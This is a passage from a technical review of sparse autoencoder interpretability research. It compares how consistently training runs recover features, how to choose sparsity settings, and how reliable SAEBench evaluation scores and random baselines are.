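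The chance level depends heavily on the number of dimensions. With 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest match has a similarity of only about 0.15. With 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, it averages about 0.68 if sign is ignored. Song and colleagues used the smaller size in a synthetic test, where TopK SAEs had an MCC of 0.97 with the true features and L1 SAEs had 0.63. The L1 score is close to what random directions would get, so it isn't evidence of partial success.

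### How much runs agree

| Study | Network | Latents | SAE type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | TopK | 30% of latents shared by two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | TopK | 42% shared by two runs |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | TopK, k = 20 | mean similarity 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 | TopK, k = 80 | mean similarity 0.79 |

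Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't list the features a model truly uses. Song and colleagues conclude that high agreement is achievable and researchers should report it routinely. The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions. On Pythia-160M, 83% of Song and colleagues' matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, but a pair at 0.6 raises the mean and still fails a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also trained narrower SAEs than Paulo and Belrose did, and reported the settings with the highest agreement.

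Adding more runs reduces the number of unmatched latents, but slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar latent in another run fired on fragments of longer words. An unmatched latent can therefore be a real feature that other runs did not find.

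Common latents are easier to reproduce than rare ones. In the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, the mean similarity rose from 0.51 for latents that fired at most about once or twice per million tokens to 0.96 for those that fired on at least 2.7% of tokens.

### Latents that never recur

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match, meaning a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of those runs contained a match, and unstable if at most 5% did. They found that 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

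The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones and mostly responded to spelling patterns, such as words starting with "Tro". Switching off unstable latents barely affected reconstruction, while switching off a quarter as many stable ones harmed it far more. Longer training didn't eliminate the unstable latents, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

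The unstable directions from one run spanned nearly the same space as those from other runs, even though the individual latents didn't recur. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the runs found the same plane but divided it up differently.

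This is good evidence that runs can disagree because several dictionaries are equally valid, though it doesn't show that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way. The shared region in GPT-2 is also large. By one measure of dimensionality, the unstable latents filled about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones.

### Whether L1 or TopK runs agree more

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared SAE types on the same layer at the same width:

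| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 62% | 5% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

At an L0 of about 60, the L1 SAE has almost no unstable latents but explains less of the variance than the TopK SAE. Poorer reconstruction doesn't fully account for its stability, because the L1 SAE is also more stable when the two explain nearly the same share of the variance. With the L1 SAE at an L0 of 91 and the TopK SAE at 32, 76% of the L1 SAE's latents are stable, compared with 62% of the TopK SAE's.

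The L1 penalty may help repeated runs find similar latents. When many sets of latents reconstruct the activations equally well, the penalty pushes every run toward the set with the smallest total value. That set may not match the features the network uses, as with the earlier "red circle" latent, so higher agreement between runs is not enough reason to switch from TopK to L1.

Paulo and Belrose also found that L1 SAEs agree more across runs than TopK SAEs, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. On Pythia-160M, their L1 SAEs had a mean similarity of only 0.47, compared with 0.82 for TopK. Dead latents may explain part of this gap, because their L1 SAEs had many more latents that rarely or never fired. If half of an SAE's latents match perfectly and the other half are dead and match at the chance level of 0.15, the mean is only 0.58. It therefore helps to report similarity for live latents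 separately.

### Whether agreement points to a lower L0

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia-70m, using three seeds for each k. They count a latent as stable if both other runs contain a match. After 1 billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. (These percentages aren't comparable with those for GPT-2. A latent that reappears in 80% of runs has a 64% chance of appearing in both of two others, but almost no chance of appearing in 95% of 95 others.)

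These results seem to favour a much lower L0 than the roughly 200 at which sparse probing did best on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but the difference may partly reflect model size. Gemma's activations have 4.5 times as many dimensions as Pythia-70m's, so as a share of dimensions, k = 64 on Pythia-70m corresponds to 288 on Gemma, and k = 256 to 1,152. A larger network may well represent more features at once, though nobody has shown that the right L0 is a fixed share of the dimensions.

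The collapse in stability at k = 256 may also reflect failed training, because 69% of the latents were dead. Lim and colleagues argue that dead latents can't explain the drop, since only about 16% of the live ones were stable. However, the problem that left most latents dead may also have left the live ones badly trained. All the runs used a learning rate of 0.001, so trying other learning rates at k = 256 would be a useful check.

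For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the right L0 at about 200 to 250. Song and colleagues trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on the same layer, doubling k from 20 to 640. For both types, agreement between seeds was highest at k = 80, ahead of 160 and 320. These results may conflict, but the evidence is weak because Song and colleagues used only two seeds and half as many training tokens, and agreement at k = 160 may have been nearly as high. A better test would be to train SAEs with several seeds at k = 80 and k = 200, using the same width and data, and score them on both measures.

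Agreement between runs is also a questionable guide to L0 because it can favor the lowest value tested. In the TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of stable features fell steadily from 62% at k = 32 to 50% at k = 80, so choosing k by agreement would mean choosing the smallest. The JumpReLU SAEs showed almost no such trend, with 62% of features stable at an L0 of 29 and 60% at 93, so the preference for low L0 depends partly on the SAE type.

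Song and colleagues recommend choosing k by how well training runs agree, because agreement should fall when k is too low or too high. Their direct test of k used synthetic data and measured similarity to the true features instead of agreement between runs. Similarity peaked at the true value, k = 8, and fell faster below it than above, so they suggest erring high, at 1.2 to 1.5 times the estimated value. But the data also had 8 dimensions. Any 8 independent directions can reproduce every activation in that space, so the peak may reflect the number of dimensions as much as the number of active features.

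### Raising agreement without better features

The easiest way to make two runs agree is to start them with the same decoder directions. Archetypal SAEs, introduced by Fel and colleagues in 2025, require each decoder direction to stay close to a weighted average of typical activations. A clustering algorithm selects these activations, and every run uses the same ones as its initial decoder directions. Fel and colleagues reported much higher agreement between runs than for ordinary SAEs and attributed it to the constraint.

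Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, tested this by giving ordinary TopK SAEs the same starting directions. They measured the distance between runs as 1 minus the mean similarity of matched pairs:

| SAE | Starting directions | Distance, image model | Distance, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | shared | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK | shared | 0.068 | 0.112 |

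The ordinary SAEs with a shared start agreed more than the archetypal ones, so the archetypal constraint wasn't needed for the agreement. With random starts on the language model, ordinary runs also converged faster. After 50 million tokens, the average distance to the closest match was about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs and 0.35 for archetypal ones. The tests covered one image class and one layer of Pythia-160M, but they show that agreement at the end of training can come from the shared start.

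To check whether runs started out independent, Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance between them throughout training. If the runs converge because of the data, the distance starts high and falls. If it starts near zero, the runs were never independent. Public SAEs call for the same caution. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, which may inflate similarities between SAEs for different layers.

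Paulo and Belrose, Song et al., Gerasimov et al., and Lim et al. each trained all their runs on the same activations in the same order, so their results measure only sensitivity to the initial weights. Agreement between runs would probably be lower if the data order also varied.

A large constant offset in the activations can inflate agreement between runs, just as it can inflate c_dec. In the Pythia-160M test, the average similarity between different cluster centres fell from 0.36 to 0.002 when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation.

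Choosing a narrower SAE can also raise the percentage of latents shared between runs. A wider SAE may have a smaller percentage of shared latents but more of them in total, as in the replication of Conjecture's study, so the number of shared latents is more informative than the percentage for comparing widths.

Finally, one can select for stability directly. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained an SAE built from them. It had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary SAE and explained almost as much variance. This is a sensible way to build a more reproducible SAE, but because its latents were selected for recurring across runs, their high agreement is not evidence that the original settings were right.

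### Predicting stability from a single run

Training three or more SAEs at every setting takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to use one run to predict which latents are stable. Their model uses six statistics, including how often a latent fires, how strongly it fires, and how much worse the reconstruction is without it. Given one stable and one unstable latent from a Pythia-70m SAE with k = 64, the model ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% using firing frequency alone.

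The best single statistic, at 82%, was neighbour crowding, the average similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten closest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They checked that matched latents in crowded regions fire on the same tokens, so these aren't accidental matches with a nearby direction.

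This result is compatible with c_dec, even though more overlap between latents is a warning sign under that measure. c_dec averages over all pairs, so an SAE can have a few tight groups of related latents and still have a low c_dec if most pairs barely overlap. But latents that have all absorbed part of the same common feature are also crowded together. If every run mixes the features in the same way, those latents will be stable too, so crowding can't separate good latents from consistently mixed ones.

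Another predictor is the dot product of a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that this value correlates at 0.65 with the latent's similarity to its closest match in a larger SAE. For most latents, the value is near 0 or 1. When they forced it to be exactly 1 for every latent, runs agreed more and reconstruction generally improved. It can't serve as a predictor in SAEs trained this way, because it is the same for every latent.

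These predictors are more useful for deciding which latents to trust than for choosing settings. Lim and colleagues' model worked almost as well on Pythia-160M, but its accuracy fell from 87% to 70% when they fitted it to SAEs trained on 50 million tokens and applied it to SAEs trained on 1 billion. A difference in predicted stability between two settings could therefore be a prediction error, so comparing settings still requires repeated runs.

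## Scoring features on tasks and by their explanations

Repeated training runs can agree on latents that match nothing in the network, so researchers also test latents against concepts people already understand. They check whether a few latents can detect or change a concept, and whether a written description of a latent predicts when it fires. They usually use SAEBench, a set of tests by Karvonen and colleagues. The scores of candidate settings often differ by only one or two hundredths, so anyone tuning an SAE needs to know whether gaps that small are real.

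### How each score works

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents detect a labelled concept, such as whether a text is in French. For each text, the code averages every latent's value over the tokens. It picks the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a simple classifier on those k averages. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts. If one latent averages 2.0 on French texts and 0.1 on all others, and no other latent has a larger gap, the classifier for k = 1 is a cut-off somewhere between those values. SAEBench's original version has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, including biographies, product reviews and computer code. A later version uses 113 datasets and tunes each classifier more carefully.

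Automated interpretation needs no labelled concepts. One language model reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a short description. A second model sees only the description and a shuffled set of new texts, and predicts which of them activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents by default. In SAEBench, each set has 10 random texts and 4 that activate the latent. Most latents rarely fire on random text, so always predicting "no" would be right about 10 times out of 14, for a score of 0.71. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses 50 texts of each kind. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, because always predicting "no" would score 0.5 in this one.

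Loss recovered is the score used earlier to compare SAEs trained on different amounts of data:

loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_original − H_zero)

The H terms are the network's prediction losses with the SAE's reconstructions, with all activations set to zero, and with the original activations. If the loss is 2.5 normally, 2.6 with the SAE and 12 with zeros, the score is (12 − 2.6)/(12 − 2.5), or about 0.99. This score is another measure of reconstruction, so an SAE that mixes features may still score well.

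The other three scores measure the effect of editing latents. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses texts in several classes, such as biographies of dentists, architects and attorneys. Researchers train one classifier per class on the network's activations, find the N latents that contribute most to the dentist classifier, and set them to zero. If the dentist classifier then loses 25 points of accuracy and the others lose 5 on average, the score for dentists is 0.20. A high score means that a few latents represent most of one concept and little of the others.

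Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on data in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it learns to rely partly on gender. Researchers set the N latents most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on balanced data. If its accuracy rises from 65% to 74%, and a classifier trained on balanced data reaches 95%, the score is (74 − 65)/(95 − 65) = 0.3.

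RAVEL, the test about Paris and Japan mentioned earlier, checks whether editing latents can change one of the network's answers without changing another. It encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo", learns which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the decoded result back into the network. The cause score measures how often the country changes as intended, and the isolation score measures how often the language stays French. The overall score is their average. Learning which latents to copy takes 7,000 examples, so a high score doesn't require any single latent to stand for "country".

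Chanin tested which parts of an SAE these scores depend on by making two damaged copies of a JumpReLU SAE with about 16,000 latents. One had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, and the other had random weights throughout, with a threshold that kept L0 at about 125.

| Score | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
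| 113-dataset probing, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Probing and automated interpretation use only the encoder, so scrambling the decoder completely doesn't change their scores. Anyone tuning an SAE for steering, which relies on decoder directions, should include a test such as RAVEL. The random SAE is a more realistic baseline than 0.5. On 113-dataset probing, the trained SAE scores 0.136 higher than the random one, so a gain of 0.01 is about 7% of that difference.

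### What SAEBench found about width and sparsity

Karvonen and colleagues trained seven types of SAE at three widths and a range of L0 values. Absorption rose with width, as described earlier, and most types also did worse on SCR. The decline in SCR persisted when the researchers varied the number of latents the test removes from 5 to 500, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because a fixed number is a smaller share of a wider SAE. They suspect that splitting and absorption spread each concept over more latents. Undertraining may also contribute, because they trained every SAE on 500 million tokens, whatever its width.

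Latents were often easier to interpret at a low L0, while probing and SCR scores sometimes peaked at moderate values. RAVEL and TPP scores were best at an L0 above 400. The range of 50 to 150 mentioned earlier is a compromise among these results, not an estimate of how many features an average input contains, so it doesn't contradict the estimate of about 200 from decoder overlap.

A badly trained SAE can score well on these tests. In the first release of SAEBench, L1 SAEs had unusually little absorption. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training method, L1 SAEs had more absorption than any other type. The researchers now believe the first L1 SAEs scored well because so many of their latents were dead. It is therefore worth counting dead latents before comparing absorption scores.

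Settings tuned on a small model to save compute may not suit a larger one. For example, Matryoshka SAEs did much better than other types on SCR with Gemma 2 2B but not with Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less robustly.

### How much a score changes when the SAE doesn't

Chanin, also an author of SAEBench, audited six of its scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* To measure noise, Chanin evaluated a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents, five times using different random seeds.

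| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113-dataset probing, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 113-dataset probing, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Original probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Original probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
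| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column shows the smallest difference in score between two SAEs, each evaluated once, that would be statistically significant at the 5% level. If a score has standard deviation s, the difference between two such scores has standard deviation √2 × s. We would multiply this by 1.96 if s were known, but because s is estimated from only five runs, we multiply by 2.78, which gives a threshold of about 3.93s.

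At TPP's standard setting of 10 latents, the mean score was 0.025 and the standard deviation was 0.010. The threshold is therefore about 0.04, which is larger than the mean score. Noise also varied by up to a factor of two among the four SAEs Chanin tested this way, so the thresholds are only a rough guide for other SAEs.

Automated interpretation scores also depend on which language models serve as explainer and judge. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested two models in these roles, then swapped them. For one SAE on Pythia-1.4B, the score was 0.551 with the models in one order and 0.669 in the other, where 0.5 is chance. A change to the SAE raised the first score by 0.18 but the second by only 0.07. Scores are therefore comparable only if the same models play the same roles.

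### Choosing between 0.800 and 0.805

Suppose we train one SAE with an L0 of 100 and another with an L0 of 200, and they score 0.800 and 0.805 when probed on 113 datasets with five latents. The gap of 0.005 is below the threshold of 0.008, so we can't conclude that the second SAE is better.

Evaluating each SAE several times and averaging the scores would reduce the noise. By Chanin's formula, the threshold falls to about 2.3s (0.0045 here) with three evaluations of each SAE and 1.5s (0.003) with five. The paper gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from the formula. If the averages were still 0.800 and 0.805 after three evaluations each, the gap of 0.005 would just exceed the threshold.

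Even then, we would know only that one trained SAE scores higher than another. To choose an L0, we need to know whether SAEs trained with an L0 of 200 generally score higher. A new training run with the same settings could give a different score, and the threshold doesn't account for this variation because it is based on repeated evaluations of one SAE.

Scores can vary by more than 0.005 between training runs. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained several versions of an SAE three times each and scored them on one-latent probing. Two versions averaged 0.808 and 0.813, with spreads of 0.006 and 0.013 between runs, so their order could easily change with new seeds. Another version averaged 0.667 with a spread of 0.003, and its gap from the other two is too large for seed variation to plausibly explain.

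A small gap can also be statistically significant without settling the choice. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* trained one SAE with its new method and one with ordinary training, both on Pythia-160M, and compared them by probing on 60 groups of concepts. The new SAE scored about 0.004 lower, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, and it scored lower in all ten repetitions of the probing. The paper limits its conclusion to these two SAEs because it trained only one pair.

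In our example, the two L0 values are tied unless more training runs separate them. A tie is still useful for checking whether a change does harm, which is how *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses probing. When the classifier could use all latents, its SAE averaged 93.71% accuracy and the SAE it started from averaged 93.69%, so the paper concludes only that its better reconstruction did not lower probing accuracy.

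### Telling similar SAEs apart

Chanin also measured the effect of training seeds, using four variants of a Matryoshka SAE. The variants differed only in how many inner widths each training step used, which is the kind of small change people often test. Chanin trained each variant from three seeds, scored its checkpoints, and split the variation in each score into three parts.

| Score | Between variants | Between seeds | Between checkpoints |
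|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (MSE) | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| 113-dataset probing, 5 latents | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| RAVEL, overall | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretation | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Original probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

The variants explained more than 20% of the variation in only seven of the 34 measures in this test. Pure noise would exceed 20% less than once in 1,000 tries. Four of the seven were the share of live latents and three measures of reconstruction, which earlier sections showed to be poor guides to features. The other three were probing on 113 datasets with one latent, the same probing with five latents, and the overall RAVEL score.

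Even among the measures that could separate the variants, the best variant depended on the measure. For all three seeds, sampling one inner width per step gave the best reconstruction, while sampling two gave the best results for probing with five latents on 113 datasets. On the original one-latent probing test, a different variant was best for each seed, so the choice of a researcher who trained each variant once would depend mostly on the seed.

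The tests are better at telling SAEs apart when the SAEs differ more. Chanin compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with k = 50 and k = 100, and probing on 113 datasets distinguished them throughout training. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for these SAEs, compared with 0.08 for the similar Matryoshka variants. This suggests that benchmarks are useful for coarse choices, such as whether to double L0, but not for fine adjustments.

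Over 1.5 billion tokens of training, the same four SAEs improved on probing, automated interpretation and overall RAVEL. TPP scores measured with 10 or fewer latents removed also improved, but those measured with 50 or more fell. SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, even at the standard setting of 10 latents.

When a score falls during training, Chanin takes this as a sign that the score measures something other than quality. But an SAE could get worse at isolating concepts as it trains, by absorbing more features. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data sometimes had less absorption. Still, TPP rose at one setting and fell at another for the same SAEs, so it can't be a good measure of overall quality at both.

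### Checking the scores against known features

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and built synthetic versions of probing, TPP and SCR. For example, a probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is present, or whether at least one of two features is present. Automated interpretation and RAVEL require real language, so Chanin couldn't test them this way.

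This table gives the rank correlation between each score and each of the two ground-truth measures. The correlation is 1 if the score puts the SAEs in the correct order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if the order is reversed.

| Score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for one feature, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing for one feature, 4 latents | 0.76 | 0.46 |
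| Probing for one feature, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing for combinations, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing scores correlate fairly well with MCC. The correlation drops when the classifier can use 16 latents to find one feature, because almost every SAE then scores above 0.99, even though their MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. Scores can differ more on harder tasks that combine two or three features.

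Probing is a weaker guide to F1, because F1 also depends on latents not firing when their feature is absent, and a classifier's threshold can filter out weak false firings. For most SAE types, F1 peaks at a lower L0 than MCC does, so choosing L0 by probing may give a value that is too high for using the latents directly as detectors.

TPP at its standard setting did not correlate with MCC. It correlated more strongly with MCC (0.42) on features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, where a good test should show no relationship.

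SCR at its standard setting ranked ordinary SAEs in roughly the right order. But when Chanin added an artificial SAE with perfect directions and firings, that SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Tuning for SCR beyond a certain point could therefore move an SAE away from the true features.

Chanin also tried three altered versions of the synthetic data, and SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across them. But each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, and probing's correlation with MCC varied just as widely, from 0 to 1. These results are therefore weak evidence against SCR in particular.

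Chanin recommends dropping TPP and SCR. This weakens the SAEBench findings that SCR declines with width and that TPP scores are higher at a high L0. It doesn't affect the finding that absorption rises with width, because the audit didn't cover the absorption score.

### Random baselines

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an SAE needs to learn good features to score well. It compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which some weights stay at or near their random starting values. One version freezes all decoder directions, and another freezes all encoder rows. The "soft-frozen" version, described earlier, limits how far each decoder direction can turn. In every version, the remaining weights train normally.

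The soft-frozen SAEs scored close to ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on one-latent probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. SAEs with fully frozen decoders also did about as well as ordinary ones on probing, with both kinds of BatchTopK SAE scoring 0.70 at an L0 of 225. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a given concept by chance, and probing picks the best ones.

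Fully frozen SAEs did worse on other tests. With a frozen decoder, the RAVEL score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6 for BatchTopK SAEs, and explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for a JumpReLU SAE. The near-ties across all the tests come from the soft-frozen version. Its encoder is unrestricted, and its decoder directions can turn by up to 37 degrees, far enough to reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Two unrelated directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

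The probing test was also noisy. Chanin estimates that two single evaluations must differ by 0.035 to be distinguishable, and the soft-frozen SAEs were only 0.03 behind. Most of the paper's comparisons across L0 use a single run, so they could miss a real difference of that size.

Chanin's SAE with random weights throughout scored well below the intact SAE on all six tests, which partly answers the challenge. The two results are compatible because the tests can detect an SAE that has learned nothing, but may not distinguish accurate directions from rough ones.

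*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found similar evidence in image models. It used images with labelled concepts to compare trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. Only a few scores clearly separated the trained SAEs from these baselines, including one that matches latents to the labels and computes F1. But an untrained SAE is easier to detect than a soft-frozen one, so this doesn't show that the same scores would detect a soft-frozen SAE. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

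Another baseline randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found that SAEs trained on untrained models had latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. This can happen because even an untrained model's activations depend on the input words, so a latent can fire on a particular word and be easy to describe.

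In a similar comparison on Pythia-1B, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs for the trained model did only slightly better than SAEs for the untrained model on automated interpretation, but much better on probing. High interpretation scores are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned. Part of the probing gap comes from the models rather than the SAEs, since classifiers using the full activations reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one.

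Before using a test for tuning, one can train a soft-frozen SAE with the same width and L0 as a candidate SAE and compare their scores on the test. If the test can't distinguish those two, it is unlikely to distinguish SAEs with neighbouring values of L0.

### Comparison with ordinary classifiers

Probing scores compare SAEs with one another, but anyone who has labels could also train a classifier on the full activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE latents against such baselines in conditions chosen because they might favour SAEs, such as scarce data, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Logistic regression on the full activations generally did better than the SAE latents.

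SAE classifiers did beat ordinary ones on some individual datasets, but no combination of the two kinds consistently beat combinations of ordinary classifiers alone. SAEs also looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods achieved similar results.

These results matter most for deciding whether to tune an SAE at all. An ordinary classifier is a better starting point for detecting one known concept when labelled examples are available. An SAE is more useful when the concepts aren't known in advance. Probing tasks can't directly measure how well an SAE finds unknown concepts, but they can still help to compare two SAEs, even if an ordinary classifier would beat both.

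The choice of datasets also affects these comparisons. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a new type of SAE that beat existing ones on SAEBench's original five-dataset probing test at both layers and both sparsity levels tried. On the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled, it was only marginally better. A setting's lead on five datasets may be specific to those datasets, so the larger test is better for tuning.

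### When there are no labelled concepts

Probing, TPP, SCR and RAVEL all need labels, which may not exist for a model of proteins or genomes. Automated interpretation needs a language model that can identify what a set of inputs has in common, which may be much harder for stretches of DNA than for English text.

Some biological models have partial labels. For the protein model ESM3, Simon and colleagues could check latents against 187 known concepts. A probing test built from such a list can help rule out bad settings, but it covers only what biologists already know, and many people train SAEs on these models to find something new.

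Even for language models, labeled tasks test only a small fraction of an SAE's latents. With one latent per task, SAEBench's 35 original probing tasks test at most 35 of 65,536 latents, or about 0.05%. The 113-dataset version, with five latents per task, tests at most 565, or under 1%. Choosing hyperparameters by these scores assumes that the untested latents improve along with the tested ones.

Without labels, the remaining measures are reconstruction, the effect of reconstructions on the model's own predictions, dead latents, decoder overlap (c_dec) and agreement between runs. The frozen baselines also need no labels, so they can help check these measures. For example, an SAE whose decoder directions are frozen at uniformly random values has the background c_dec expected of random directions, although its decoder has learned nothing. A low c_dec is therefore meaningful only when comparing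 SAEs that trained normally. Agreement between runs passes this check if each run has its own random start, because two frozen decoders would then match only by chance.

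## Running the search and deciding between candidates

A sweep over widths, learning rates and sparsity levels can leave a researcher with dozens of SAEs and several scores for each. The researcher then needs a rule for choosing one, and recent papers use very different rules.

### Rules in published work

One approach is to fix the reconstruction quality in advance and look for the settings with the smallest L0. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, with a target of close to 90% of the variance explained. They searched the learning rate, width and sparsity together only on a one-layer language model. For Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, they kept the learning rate, chose widths that gave a similar number of latents, and varied only the sparsity.

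The rule applies a 90% target to every layer, but that target can be too high or too low. On SynthSAEBench, BatchTopK SAEs explained only 79% of the variance at the L0 with the best F1, so a 90% target would have pushed L0 much too high. On the genome model Evo1, an SAE could pass 90% by reconstructing only the four directions that dominate the model's activations. Preferring the smallest L0 also risks choosing an SAE that mixes correlated features, because mixing them is one way to reach a reconstruction target with fewer active latents.

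*Concepts from Representations* (2026) tried five learning rates and five L1 coefficients and compared reconstruction errors on validation data. This comparison works for choosing the learning rate if L0 is held equal. For the L1 coefficient, it mostly selects the weakest penalty in the search, so the result depends on the range searched.

Other papers fix L0 instead. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) chose the sparsity coefficient that brought L0 closest to 50, or to about 80 for another robot-control model. In the second model, the coefficient had to vary between layers because the same value gave very different sparsity. On a physical robot, an offset shared by all activations made up 88–95% of their length, and no coefficient brought L0 near 50 while the offset was present. A fixed target makes layers easy to compare, but it assumes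 a suitable L0 is already known, which is what an L0 sweep is meant to find out.

*AudioSAE* (2026) tried two widths and five values of k on every layer of its audio models. It chose k = 50 and the smaller width as the "best compromise" between reconstruction, sparsity, memory and inactive latents. Because it gave these four goals no weights, another researcher could defend k = 100 from the same plots.

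Jacquier and colleagues added a sparsity penalty to TopK SAEs and chose the penalty weight that gave the highest monosemanticity, the image-similarity score described earlier, while keeping reconstruction no worse than without the penalty. This constraint makes sense only if the baseline's reconstruction is worth matching. In the 50-feature toy model, it would have excluded the hand-built SAE with the correct directions, because the SAE with mixed latents reconstructed better. The rule also wouldn't help to choose k, since their monosemanticity score is highest at the lowest k and reconstruction is best at the highest.

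For SAE types that can't set L0 exactly, *Beyond SAEs* considers runs within 15% of the target L0 and picks the one with the highest product of agreement between seeds and the share of usable latents, meaning those that are neither dead nor duplicated. The usable share matters because duplicates inflate agreement. On the image model CLIP, one variant of the paper's method had an agreement of 0.85 but only 55% usable latents, for a product of 0.47. The full method had an agreement of 0.78 and almost no duplicates, for a product of 0.78. Removing near-duplicates from the variant lowered its agreement to 0.78 as well.

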